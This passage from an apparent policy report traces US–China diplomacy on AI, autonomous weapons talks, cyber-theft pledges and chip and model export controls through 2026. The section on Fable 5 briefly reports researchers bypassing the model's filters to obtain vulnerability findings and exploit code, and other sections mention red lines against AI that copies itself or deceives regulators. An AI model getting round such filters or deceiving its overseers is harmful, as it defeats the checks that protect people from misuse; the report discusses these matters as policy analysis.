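Changing the list has also become harder. Members decide by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues note that others have accused Russia of single-handedly blocking updates. Governments that want new controls have increasingly adopted them nationally or in smaller groups, and the United States imposed its October 2022 chip controls outside the arrangement.

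Every government in the group made the final decision on its own exports. This made it easy for both Russia and the United States to belong, but it also meant that the group could not stop a member from selling.

### The 2015 promise on cyber theft

Export licences do not prevent theft. By 2013 American officials and security companies were accusing the Chinese military of stealing designs, pricing information and negotiating plans from American firms on a huge scale. China denied it. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking companies including US Steel and Westinghouse, and China suspended a joint working group on cyber issues in response.

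In April 2015 President Obama signed an order allowing the Treasury to freeze the assets of foreigners who carried out such attacks or profited from the stolen secrets. At the end of August, with Xi due in Washington in September, American newspapers reported that the administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese companies. This threat seems to have pushed the Chinese government to act. Before the visit, Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of security, to Washington for several days of talks.

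On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets and other business information by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, with a hotline. The promise was a political commitment. Obama said that sanctions remained available.

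The wording does not cover ordinary espionage. Earlier that year the United States had discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken the records of about 22 million people from the government's personnel office. The new promise would not have forbidden that theft, and Washington didn't want it to, since American agencies steal foreign governments' secrets too. Whether a theft broke the promise therefore depended on what the thief meant to do with the files. If a Chinese intelligence service stole the weights of an AI model that finds software flaws, it would arguably keep the 2015 promise by using them for spying, but would break it by passing them to a Chinese company to help it compete. The break-in would look the same to an American investigator in either case.

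Detected intrusions fell from about 60 a month in February 2013 to fewer than 10 a month by May 2016, according to *Red Line Drawn* (2016), a report by the security company FireEye. The report examined 262 intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or working in China's interest. But the decline had begun by mid-2014, over a year before the two presidents spoke, so the promise cannot explain all of it.

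FireEye offered several other causes. Xi was bringing the armed forces' scattered hacking units under central control, and his campaign against corruption made it riskier for officers to sell stolen secrets on the side. Public exposure and the 2014 charges may have made the old methods embarrassing. Some groups had also turned to targets in Asia and Russia. The remaining hackers may also have been better at hiding. FireEye could count only the break-ins it or its customers noticed, and a move from clumsy army units to the more skilled Ministry of State Security would lower that number even if the theft continued. CrowdStrike, a rival company, reported in October 2015 that hackers it tied to the Chinese government had tried to enter seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the promise.

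These explanations are compatible, since the threat of sanctions could have given Xi another reason to impose discipline he already wanted for his own purposes. Given the timing, the promise probably explains at most part of the fall, but Meng's hurried trip suggests that Beijing took the threat seriously.

In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said publicly that China was breaking the agreement. The next month US prosecutors charged two men who, they said, had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. According to the charges, the men's group had broken into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, which gave it access to customers in at least a dozen countries. American officials called this a violation of the 2015 promise. China called the accusation a fabrication. By then the United States had imposed tariffs on Chinese goods,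 citing cyber theft among its reasons, so Beijing had less to gain from keeping the promise than in 2015.

Neither side could prove its case. The United States would not reveal all its evidence, because that would show Chinese hackers how it had caught them, and China had never accepted that its government was stealing. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that officials in Washington believe, in hindsight, that the cyber agreement put American companies at a disadvantage.

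Still, the episode is some evidence that a promise is worth having even when inspectors can't check compliance. Victims and their security companies detected enough break-ins to make cheating risky, and the promise gave Washington a standard to cite when it complained. The threatened penalty decided the result, and it restrained China most while it was credible but not yet imposed.

### Autonomous weapons

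Official talks about AI itself began in May 2014, when governments met in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. A 1995 protocol had banned blinding lasers before armies put them into general use, so it was reasonable to hope for another early ban. The convention now has 128 parties, which decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

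For years, governments discussing autonomous weapons couldn't agree even on what they were discussing. A group of government experts took over the talks in 2017. In 2021 its members were still choosing among options that ranged from a treaty to no new measures, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At that December's review conference, Japan, the United States, Australia, South Korea, India, Russia and Israel all opposed negotiations on binding rules, partly because such weapons react faster and keep soldiers out of danger, according to The Japan Times' *Japan and U.S. block advancement in U.N. talks on autonomous weapons* (2021). China said it did not object to binding rules, on the large condition that governments first agreed on definitions. In its own papers, China had described an unacceptable weapon as one that, among other things, kills indiscriminately,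 cannot be stopped once launched and changes its behaviour by learning. Few armies would want a weapon like that, so a ban on it would barely restrict China.

In 2023 the parties gave the experts three years to write a "set of elements" for an agreement, without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. The group met for 30 days in all. By the end of 2025 its draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The group adopted a final report on 4 September 2026.

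The report calls for human judgement and control over autonomous weapons and restricts those that cannot comply with the laws of war. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what certain states, including Russia and the United States, weakened in the last days of the talks. The final text leaves out design and development, ethics, and any mention of whether a weapon is predictable or its decisions explainable. An agreement that omits design and development would govern how armies use autonomous weapons but leave states free to build them. An agreement to limit the spread of AI capabilities would need to cover design and development too.

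The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, shows how differently governments responded to the same report. Austria wanted negotiations at once and warned that another round of discussion would settle nothing. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions, argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. The United States praised the definition but asked for more time, during which states would voluntarily describe their own practices. India warned against stigmatising new technology. China spoke briefly, asking for a mandate that everyone could accept.

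Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed starting negotiations at the review conference of 16–20 November. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and the talks ran past 4 a.m. the next day, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. They agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a significant achievement and pointed out that a binding treaty was still possible. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, complained in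 Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that states had agreed merely to keep talking.

Both are right, but many states support negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in favour of negotiations in September, including a majority of the convention's parties (70). In October, 163 states voted for a General Assembly committee resolution calling for an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), though a vote for a resolution is a weaker signal than a demand for binding rules.

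The majority could leave the CCW and write a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither of those treaties. Because the CCW works by consensus, the states building autonomous weapons can veto any rule there, and they could ignore a treaty made elsewhere. Their opposition has decided the outcome so far, more than any difficulty over definitions.

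### Declarations on military AI

Political declarations are easier to agree on because nobody needs to sign them. Governments have produced four on military AI since 2023. Three came from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The United States launched the other, the Political Declaration, at the first summit.

| Text | Date | States endorsing | United States | China |
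|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration | February 2023 | 54 by March 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | 45 by mid-2026 | No | No |

Russia endorsed none of them. It was not invited to The Hague, and Israel attended but did not sign, according to Computer Sweden's *Toppmöte om militär AI gav vaga resultat*.

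The Political Declaration asks states to keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command and to reduce accidents and unintended bias. It could have become a standing process. In March 2024 the State Department hosted participants from 60 countries at the first plenary meeting, and the endorsing states planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). No treaty obliged the United States to continue the process, and Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that it stopped in 2025 under the Trump administration.

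The text of the third REAIM summit went little further than those of the first two, but only 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed it on the day. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, notes that it was the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China supported. A later list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has ten more states, but neither of those two countries is on it.

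The United States objects partly to the UN as the venue. In late 2025, it was one of five states that voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI, which 167 supported. Its *Explanation of vote* rejected any UN effort to control AI, but welcomed discussions outside the UN with other countries about military AI.

China's refusals also depend on the setting. According to Just Security, it rejected the Seoul text mainly because of a passage on keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two months later Xi affirmed much the same principle in a meeting with Biden.

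## 2023 to 2025: the first US–China talks on AI and why they lapsed

The United States and China first endorsed a common text on the dangers of advanced AI in November 2023. Over the next two years they held one official meeting on the subject, co-sponsored two UN resolutions and agreed on a one-sentence statement about nuclear weapons. At the end of 2025 they had not set a date for a second meeting.

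### Bletchley and Woodside

The first text came out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, to which Britain invited China over the objections of some British politicians. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). According to the declaration, a frontier model could do serious harm if people deliberately misused it, or if its developers lost control of it because its aims differed from theirs. The declaration names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. The signatories promised to study these risks together and write their own national policies, but accepted no limit on training, publishing or selling a model.

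China did not take part in the more practical talks on the second day, when governments and companies discussed how to test new models. *Safety Testing* (2023), the British chair's statement, lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, none of them Chinese. At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers agreed that a model able to help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons would pose a severe risk. China did not join their statement, but the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) signed the safety pledges that companies made there, as Siddiqui and colleagues note.

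Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed to hold government talks on AI. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the purpose was to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), mentions the talks without giving a purpose. It lists AI with trade, agriculture and climate change as an area for cooperation, and records Xi's complaint that American export controls deprive the Chinese people of their right to development. The Carnegie Endowment noted at the time that the Chinese account was vaguer on AI. Each delegation seems to have gone to the talks with expectations that matched its own government's account.

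### Geneva, May 2024

The talks took six months to arrange. In April 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed in Beijing to hold them. US officials then stressed that Washington's policies were not up for negotiation, according to TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024). Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) quoted one official who expected an exchange of views on the risks of advanced systems and no particular "deliverables". The Americans also planned to raise the Chinese military's growing use of AI.

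The two governments announced different agendas. The White House (2024) listed only the risks of advanced AI systems. China's foreign ministry listed the technology's risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The last item left room to discuss export controls.

The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each side met on 14 May. The heads of the American delegation were Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. They brought colleagues from the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the other side, according to a translation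 in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

Afterwards each government published its own account. The White House (2024) described a "candid and constructive" discussion of how each country manages AI risk, in which the Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". According to the Chinese account, carried by CGTN in *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and objected to American "restrictions and repression". Neither account mentions the other side's complaint, loss of control over AI, or any way of keeping dangerous models from third parties. The governments issued no joint statement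 and set no date for another round.

The Los Angeles Times, which spoke to four attendees, gives the fullest account of the meeting. They recalled that the Americans arrived with high hopes, that the Chinese dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic, and that the conversation quickly turned to export controls. This fits the Chinese readout. The "high hopes" are harder to reconcile with what American officials had told reporters beforehand, unless those officials were playing down their expectations.

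Military uses of AI probably came up at the meeting, but they were at most one subject among several. The Americans had planned to raise them, and The Japan Times reported that both sides stressed that they wanted to avoid a nuclear war started by a computer. Brookings describes the meeting as focused on military uses, but neither readout supports that.

Many American commentators blame the choice of delegates. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The participant lists suggest that this contrast is somewhat oversimplified, since Chhabra and Center were national-security officials and the Chinese delegation included the agencies that write China's AI rules. China's choice of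 who would lead its delegation is better evidence of its priorities. A Chinese analyst wrote in Geopolitechs that month that the foreign ministry's arms control department normally negotiates on global AI governance, but Beijing had put the department for American relations in charge. The analyst concluded that China saw the talks mainly as a way to manage relations with Washington, with AI safety a secondary aim.

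Hass, who worked on China policy in the Obama White House, blames poor preparation. He calls the meeting "shambolic" and thinks the two sides should have agreed on an agenda beforehand. An agenda would have avoided some of the confusion but would not have settled the underlying disagreement. The Americans wanted to discuss restraint in AI and had ruled out bargaining over chips, the one subject on which the Chinese wanted concessions. Singer recalls that Washington rejected a "chips for safety" deal in 2024, under which it would have eased its chip controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures, and he thinks it should keep refusing. If he is right, American negotiators need a subject on which China would gain from cooperating even without more chips.

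Whether loss of control could be such a subject depends on what Chinese officials really believed about it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks they were sincere. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese leaders cared less than Americans about building AI that matches people at every kind of intellectual work, so warnings about losing control of it seemed abstract to them. He added that they tend to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the talks, doubts that the Chinese were so uninterested or unaware. He notes that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and that China trails because it lacks computing power, not because it chose another path. Better evidence of the danger might change Chinese minds if Sullivan is right, but it would not have moved them if, as Remler's view implies,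 they already understood the danger.

The Chinese side also had doubts. According to the analyst in Geopolitechs, American experts kept asking whether China would match American standards for preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities, while most Chinese experts cared more about how far the export controls would reach. Some of them thought China was already ahead on regulation. Chinese companies had to watermark AI output, use lawfully obtained training data and pass safety evaluations, whereas the United States relied on voluntary promises and an executive order that might not survive the coming election. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

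Opinions of the result vary with what people expected. The analyst called it "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" but counted a calm conversation as a success, given how tense relations were. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, concedes that the Geneva talks produced nothing significant but says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. Neither government published a list of these areas.

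### Two UN resolutions and a sentence in Lima

The United States and China agreed more easily at the United Nations, where each led one resolution on AI in 2024 and co-sponsored the other's. The General Assembly adopted both without a vote, and neither is binding or covers military uses. The American resolution, adopted in March, promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes its definition of such systems, which includes being reliable, explainable, and respectful of privacy and human rights. The Chinese resolution, adopted in July, called for helping poorer countries develop their own AI and for an open, "non-discriminatory" business environment, a phrase that suited China's case against export controls.

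Both resolutions aim to spread AI more widely. This is compatible with keeping dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them, since a hospital in Kenya doesn't need a model that writes cyber weapons. But neither text distinguishes the AI that countries should share from the AI they should withhold, and negotiators would have to make that distinction before they could limit anything.

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that their countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". China's main account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the nuclear statement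 but not the one on military AI. Both appear in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which the foreign ministry posted a few hours later. The two governments' public records therefore match more closely on Lima than on Geneva.

The sentence on nuclear weapons calls for human control only over the final decision to use them. Either country could still let AI scan satellite images for missile launches, assess an attack or recommend targets, even if a president then had only six minutes to respond to the AI's warning. The Los Angeles Times goes well beyond the text when it describes the sentence as an accord to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

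Washington had already promised more than the Lima wording on its own in 2022, when it committed to keeping a human involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, as quoted in Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. "Informing" would presumably cover the warning system as well. The passage China had objected to in the Seoul text on military AI was also broad, promising human control and involvement "for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). China may have found the Lima wording easier to accept because it covered only the decision itself. When reporters in Lima asked Sullivan how Beijing had come to agree, he left them "to fill in the gaps", according to the White House transcript, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

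Sullivan told the same reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He called the statement a starting point for reducing the risk of nuclear mistakes and said it was different from arms control.

Even so, he later wrote, the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. China is wary of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so Beijing had to differ publicly with Moscow. Lawfare suggests that the earlier American promise may also have made a joint one less attractive to China, since Washington would not be giving anything up. Brookings argues that each country had decided on this restraint for its own reasons, so the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce it. Both accounts may be true, since Beijing could have had no intention of automating its arsenal and still have spent a year deciding whether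 to say so alongside an American president.

The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* points out that a formal agreement would have to define autonomy and should ideally include every nuclear state. The Lima statement had no bearing on the spread of dangerous AI capabilities. Each government made a promise about its own weapons, which it could keep even if criminal gangs had frontier models. For talks on the spread of AI, the statement's main value was in showing that the two leaders could agree on something about the technology.

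### What the unofficial talks supplied

Experts had been discussing these subjects longer than diplomats had, and often in more detail. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, from Canada, and Andrew Yao, of Tsinghua University. Their first statement, from Ditchley Park in England, appeared just before the Bletchley summit. Wasil and Durgin record that the scientists asked governments to define red lines, require developers to show before release that a model would not cross them, and be able to shut down every copy of any model that did. Nobody could shut down every copy of an open-weight model, so for those models only the test before release would help much. The scientists also wanted leading developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety.

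At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists drew up a list of red lines for AI. Some covered systems copying themselves and deceiving regulators. Others would bar systems from substantially increasing anyone's ability to make weapons of mass destruction, or from carrying out serious cyberattacks on their own. Later meetings turned to institutions, and in Venice that September the group proposed an international body through which national safety authorities would adopt minimum measures, such as registering advanced models.

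Other unofficial groups worked on military questions. In the week of the Geneva meeting, American and Chinese experts met in Thailand, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). In one of their exercises, a fictional country's weapon kills another country's pilot because its algorithm is faulty. The participants soon realized that nobody would believe it was an accident. A former US official thought this persuaded the Chinese participants that broad principles were not enough, and the group went on to draft standards for testing weapons and investigating accidents. It also planned to discuss generative AI and chemical and biological weapons.

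One participant told DefenseScoop that the Woodside summit would probably not have produced results on AI without such groups, because officials have to be comfortable with a complicated subject before they recommend it to their leaders. This is plausible, though the participant has a stake in the claim. The Americans in the Thailand group met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to meet them again afterwards, so their ideas at least reached the government.

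Unofficial sources also suggest that the indifference attributed to China at Geneva was not universal among Chinese scientists. Wasil and Durgin collected warnings from Chinese scientists about AI that escapes control, along with a 2024 standard under which companies should watch for models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. They looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection doesn't show how common such views were, but it does show that Beijing could have sent people to Geneva who took the American concerns seriously.

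Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground more systematically. In April 2024 they gathered 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, policy papers and companies' reports on their models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each country tells its own people. Researchers read every document line by line in its original language and labelled 430 passages by the AI risk or governance method each discussed. Two of them then judged how far the countries agreed on each subject.

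| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; systems are unreliable | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; failure in unusual conditions; decisions nobody can explain | Testing models; attacking them to find flaws; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
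| Weak | Privacy | Controls on data and computing power; disclosure; liability; risk assessments; pilot schemes |

The two countries agree most on ordinary product safety, less on dangerous capabilities, and only weakly on controlling computing power, which many proposals for limiting AI depend on.

American and Chinese institutions have approached "dangerous capabilities" differently. American documents focus on how much a model adds to what a would-be weapon maker could already find on the internet. A Chinese state research institute tested whether models would discuss hazardous chemicals, but treated the subject as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model could pass this test by refusing to answer and still be dangerous once someone had removed its refusals. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one draft of a safety standard but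 removed the mention from a later draft.

Siddiqui and colleagues found firmer agreement on the theft of model weights, which documents from both countries treat as a danger. They recommend that the official US–China dialogue set up a subgroup on keeping advanced AI from non-state actors, starting with those with serious hacking skills. They would leave reliability to technical standards bodies and watermarks to industry groups. This division seems sensible because it would save officials' scarce time for subjects only governments can handle. But the agreement on theft may be less useful than it looks, since companies in each country presumably fear the other country's spies at least as much as they fear criminals.

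The study has other weaknesses, several of which it acknowledges. Public documents do not show how officials apply a rule or what they think in private, and agreement on a subject does not make it worth negotiating. The researchers settled disagreements by discussion and did not measure how often two readers would mark a passage the same way. The American sample relied heavily on the executive order that Trump revoked before the study appeared in June 2025.

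### 2025: Paris, two action plans and no second round

The new administration's vice president, JD Vance, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which China signed. The declaration contained little about dangerous capabilities, so the refusal did little direct harm to efforts against proliferation. But it meant that, of the three summits held by then, only Bletchley had produced a declaration that both Washington and Beijing endorsed.

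In July the two governments published action plans three days apart. The American plan, *Winning the Race*, called for tighter enforcement of chip controls and for resisting Chinese influence in international bodies. China's plan again gave the United Nations the central role and promised help for developing countries, and China's premier proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. Despite their different tones, both plans supported testing AI for dangers. The American plan directed the government to test frontier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The Chinese plan called for systems to test AI for risks and for countries to share information about threats.

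Both plans also encouraged open models. Brookings quotes the American plan's view that such models have "geostrategic value", and China wanted developers everywhere to build on shared code. Each government hoped the rest of the world would come to depend on its country's technology. A dangerous capability would spread furthest through open models, and because both governments had backed them, neither had much reason to raise the spread of such capabilities with the other.

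The official talks were already faltering before Trump returned. When Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, the Chinese side announced that the two governments would hold a second round at a suitable time, but the Biden administration left office five months later without one. Sullivan had admitted in Lima that he had no assurance the next administration would continue the work. He told the Los Angeles Times that he urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue and that they "didn't seem particularly interested". Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the same newspaper that policymakers saw AI as a winner-take-all race, which left almost no support for formal talks with China. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* also describes Washington as lukewarm in this period and says the two governments'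 discussions of AI centred on chip controls.

The AI talks were easy to abandon. At Woodside the two governments had set no timetable and created no permanent staff, and the Geneva meeting had given neither side a benefit it would miss. The trade talks of 2025 survived much worse disputes because each country could hurt the other, the United States with tariffs and China by withholding the rare earths that manufacturers need. Neither government yet felt that the lack of talks on AI was hurting it.

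Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. According to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), they named AI as a promising field for cooperation. They set no date for the second round of AI talks.

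## 2022 to 2026: national controls on chips and models, and what spread anyway

In October 2022, a year before the Bletchley summit, Washington imposed the export controls that Chinese officials later complained about in Geneva. It did not negotiate them with Beijing. By the end of 2026, Washington had extended the controls to rented chips and, for 18 days, to two finished models, and China had drafted its own controls. Capable models still spread, mostly because companies published them.

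### From the first chip controls to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, says the chip rules aim to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make its own. Anyone who wants to sell China a chip above a set technical threshold needs a licence.

The first ceiling combined a chip's total processing performance (TPP) with the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. TPP multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it handles. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, chips for the Chinese market that had slower connections but much the same processing power. In October 2023 BIS replaced connection speed with performance density, or processing power per unit of chip area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger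 Yard*. It also extended the licensing requirements to 43 countries, to stop buyers from routing chips through third countries.

Nvidia's H100 does nearly 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000, well above the ceiling of 4,800. The H200 has the same processing power and more memory, so the controls also barred its sale to China until January 2026, when the Commerce Department said it would consider licences for certain advanced chips case by case, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the Treasury secretary reports "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200 while the country builds up its own chip industry.

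### Chips in other people's data centres

A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. For example, a data centre in Malaysia could legally import H100s and sell time on them to a customer in Beijing. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that selling this access was not an export, because the data centre ships nothing to the user.

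The rule BIS released on 16 November 2026 reverses this for large customers. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another listed country. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

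That number is small for anyone training a leading model. The largest Chinese training runs have used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If each of 750 chips performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run of that size would take a little over two years. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips abroad to adapt a model or serve a modest number of customers, but not to train a leading model. Splitting the run between several data centres would not avoid the limit, because the rule counts linked sites together.

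The rule should also stop restricted companies from using a middleman, because it covers customers who train or provide models for them, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A foreign data centre also needs permission from BIS to start renting chips it already has to such a company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators who already have such customers must obtain permission by 17 February 2027. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, now need licences whoever the tenants are, unless the buyer is an American company that files reports.

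Enforcement depends mostly on paperwork. Suppliers must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers, and must treat a refusal to provide information as a warning sign. American officials have little direct power over foreign data centre operators, though they can refuse them further chips. A shell company with well-hidden owners could presumably pass these checks for a while.

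The rule may also face a challenge in court. WilmerHale points out that BIS had earlier lobbied Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority to act without one. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the November rule also formally removes it, including the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The United States now regulates chip rentals abroad, such as the rental of 750 chips in Kuala Lumpur, but has no standing export rule for the weights of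 finished frontier models.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Without a standing rule, the government has to improvise. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. The public version, Fable 5, had filters to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a few trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later the government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone.

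The government did not publish the order or its reasons. One press account linked the order to a hacking incident involving China, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had bypassed Fable's filters and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that every other model it tested could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from China. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, and nobody outside the government knows whether officials had other evidence.

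In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company agreed that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process with clear technical standards. It argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow way around its filters, nearly all new releases would stop.

Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the company called a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that the company says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Fable returned to users worldwide the next day, but Anthropic still limited Mythos to selected organisations and coordinated with the government on adding more.

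Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argues that the Commerce Department probably relied on its power to tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The department has often sent such letters to chip makers about particular Chinese customers, but none had covered all foreigners. Legion, a legal technology company, sued because its staff in Canada had lost access. For negotiators, the episode shows that Washington can cut off paid access within hours. But in June it could not cut off Chinese users without also cutting off Canadians, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality.

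The order also changed how companies see a supposedly voluntary scheme. Ten days earlier, the executive order that set up the classified hacking tests had invited developers to show the government advanced models for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer doubts that a company can comfortably decline when officials can impose export controls on the finished model. The administration also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved organisations.

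### China's October draft

China was considering similar measures. In the weeks after the American order, its commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreigners' access to the country's best models, according to Reuters' *Beijing weighs curbs on overseas access to China's advanced AI models*. Two people familiar with the talks said officials worried that the United States might use Mythos to find flaws in Chinese software.

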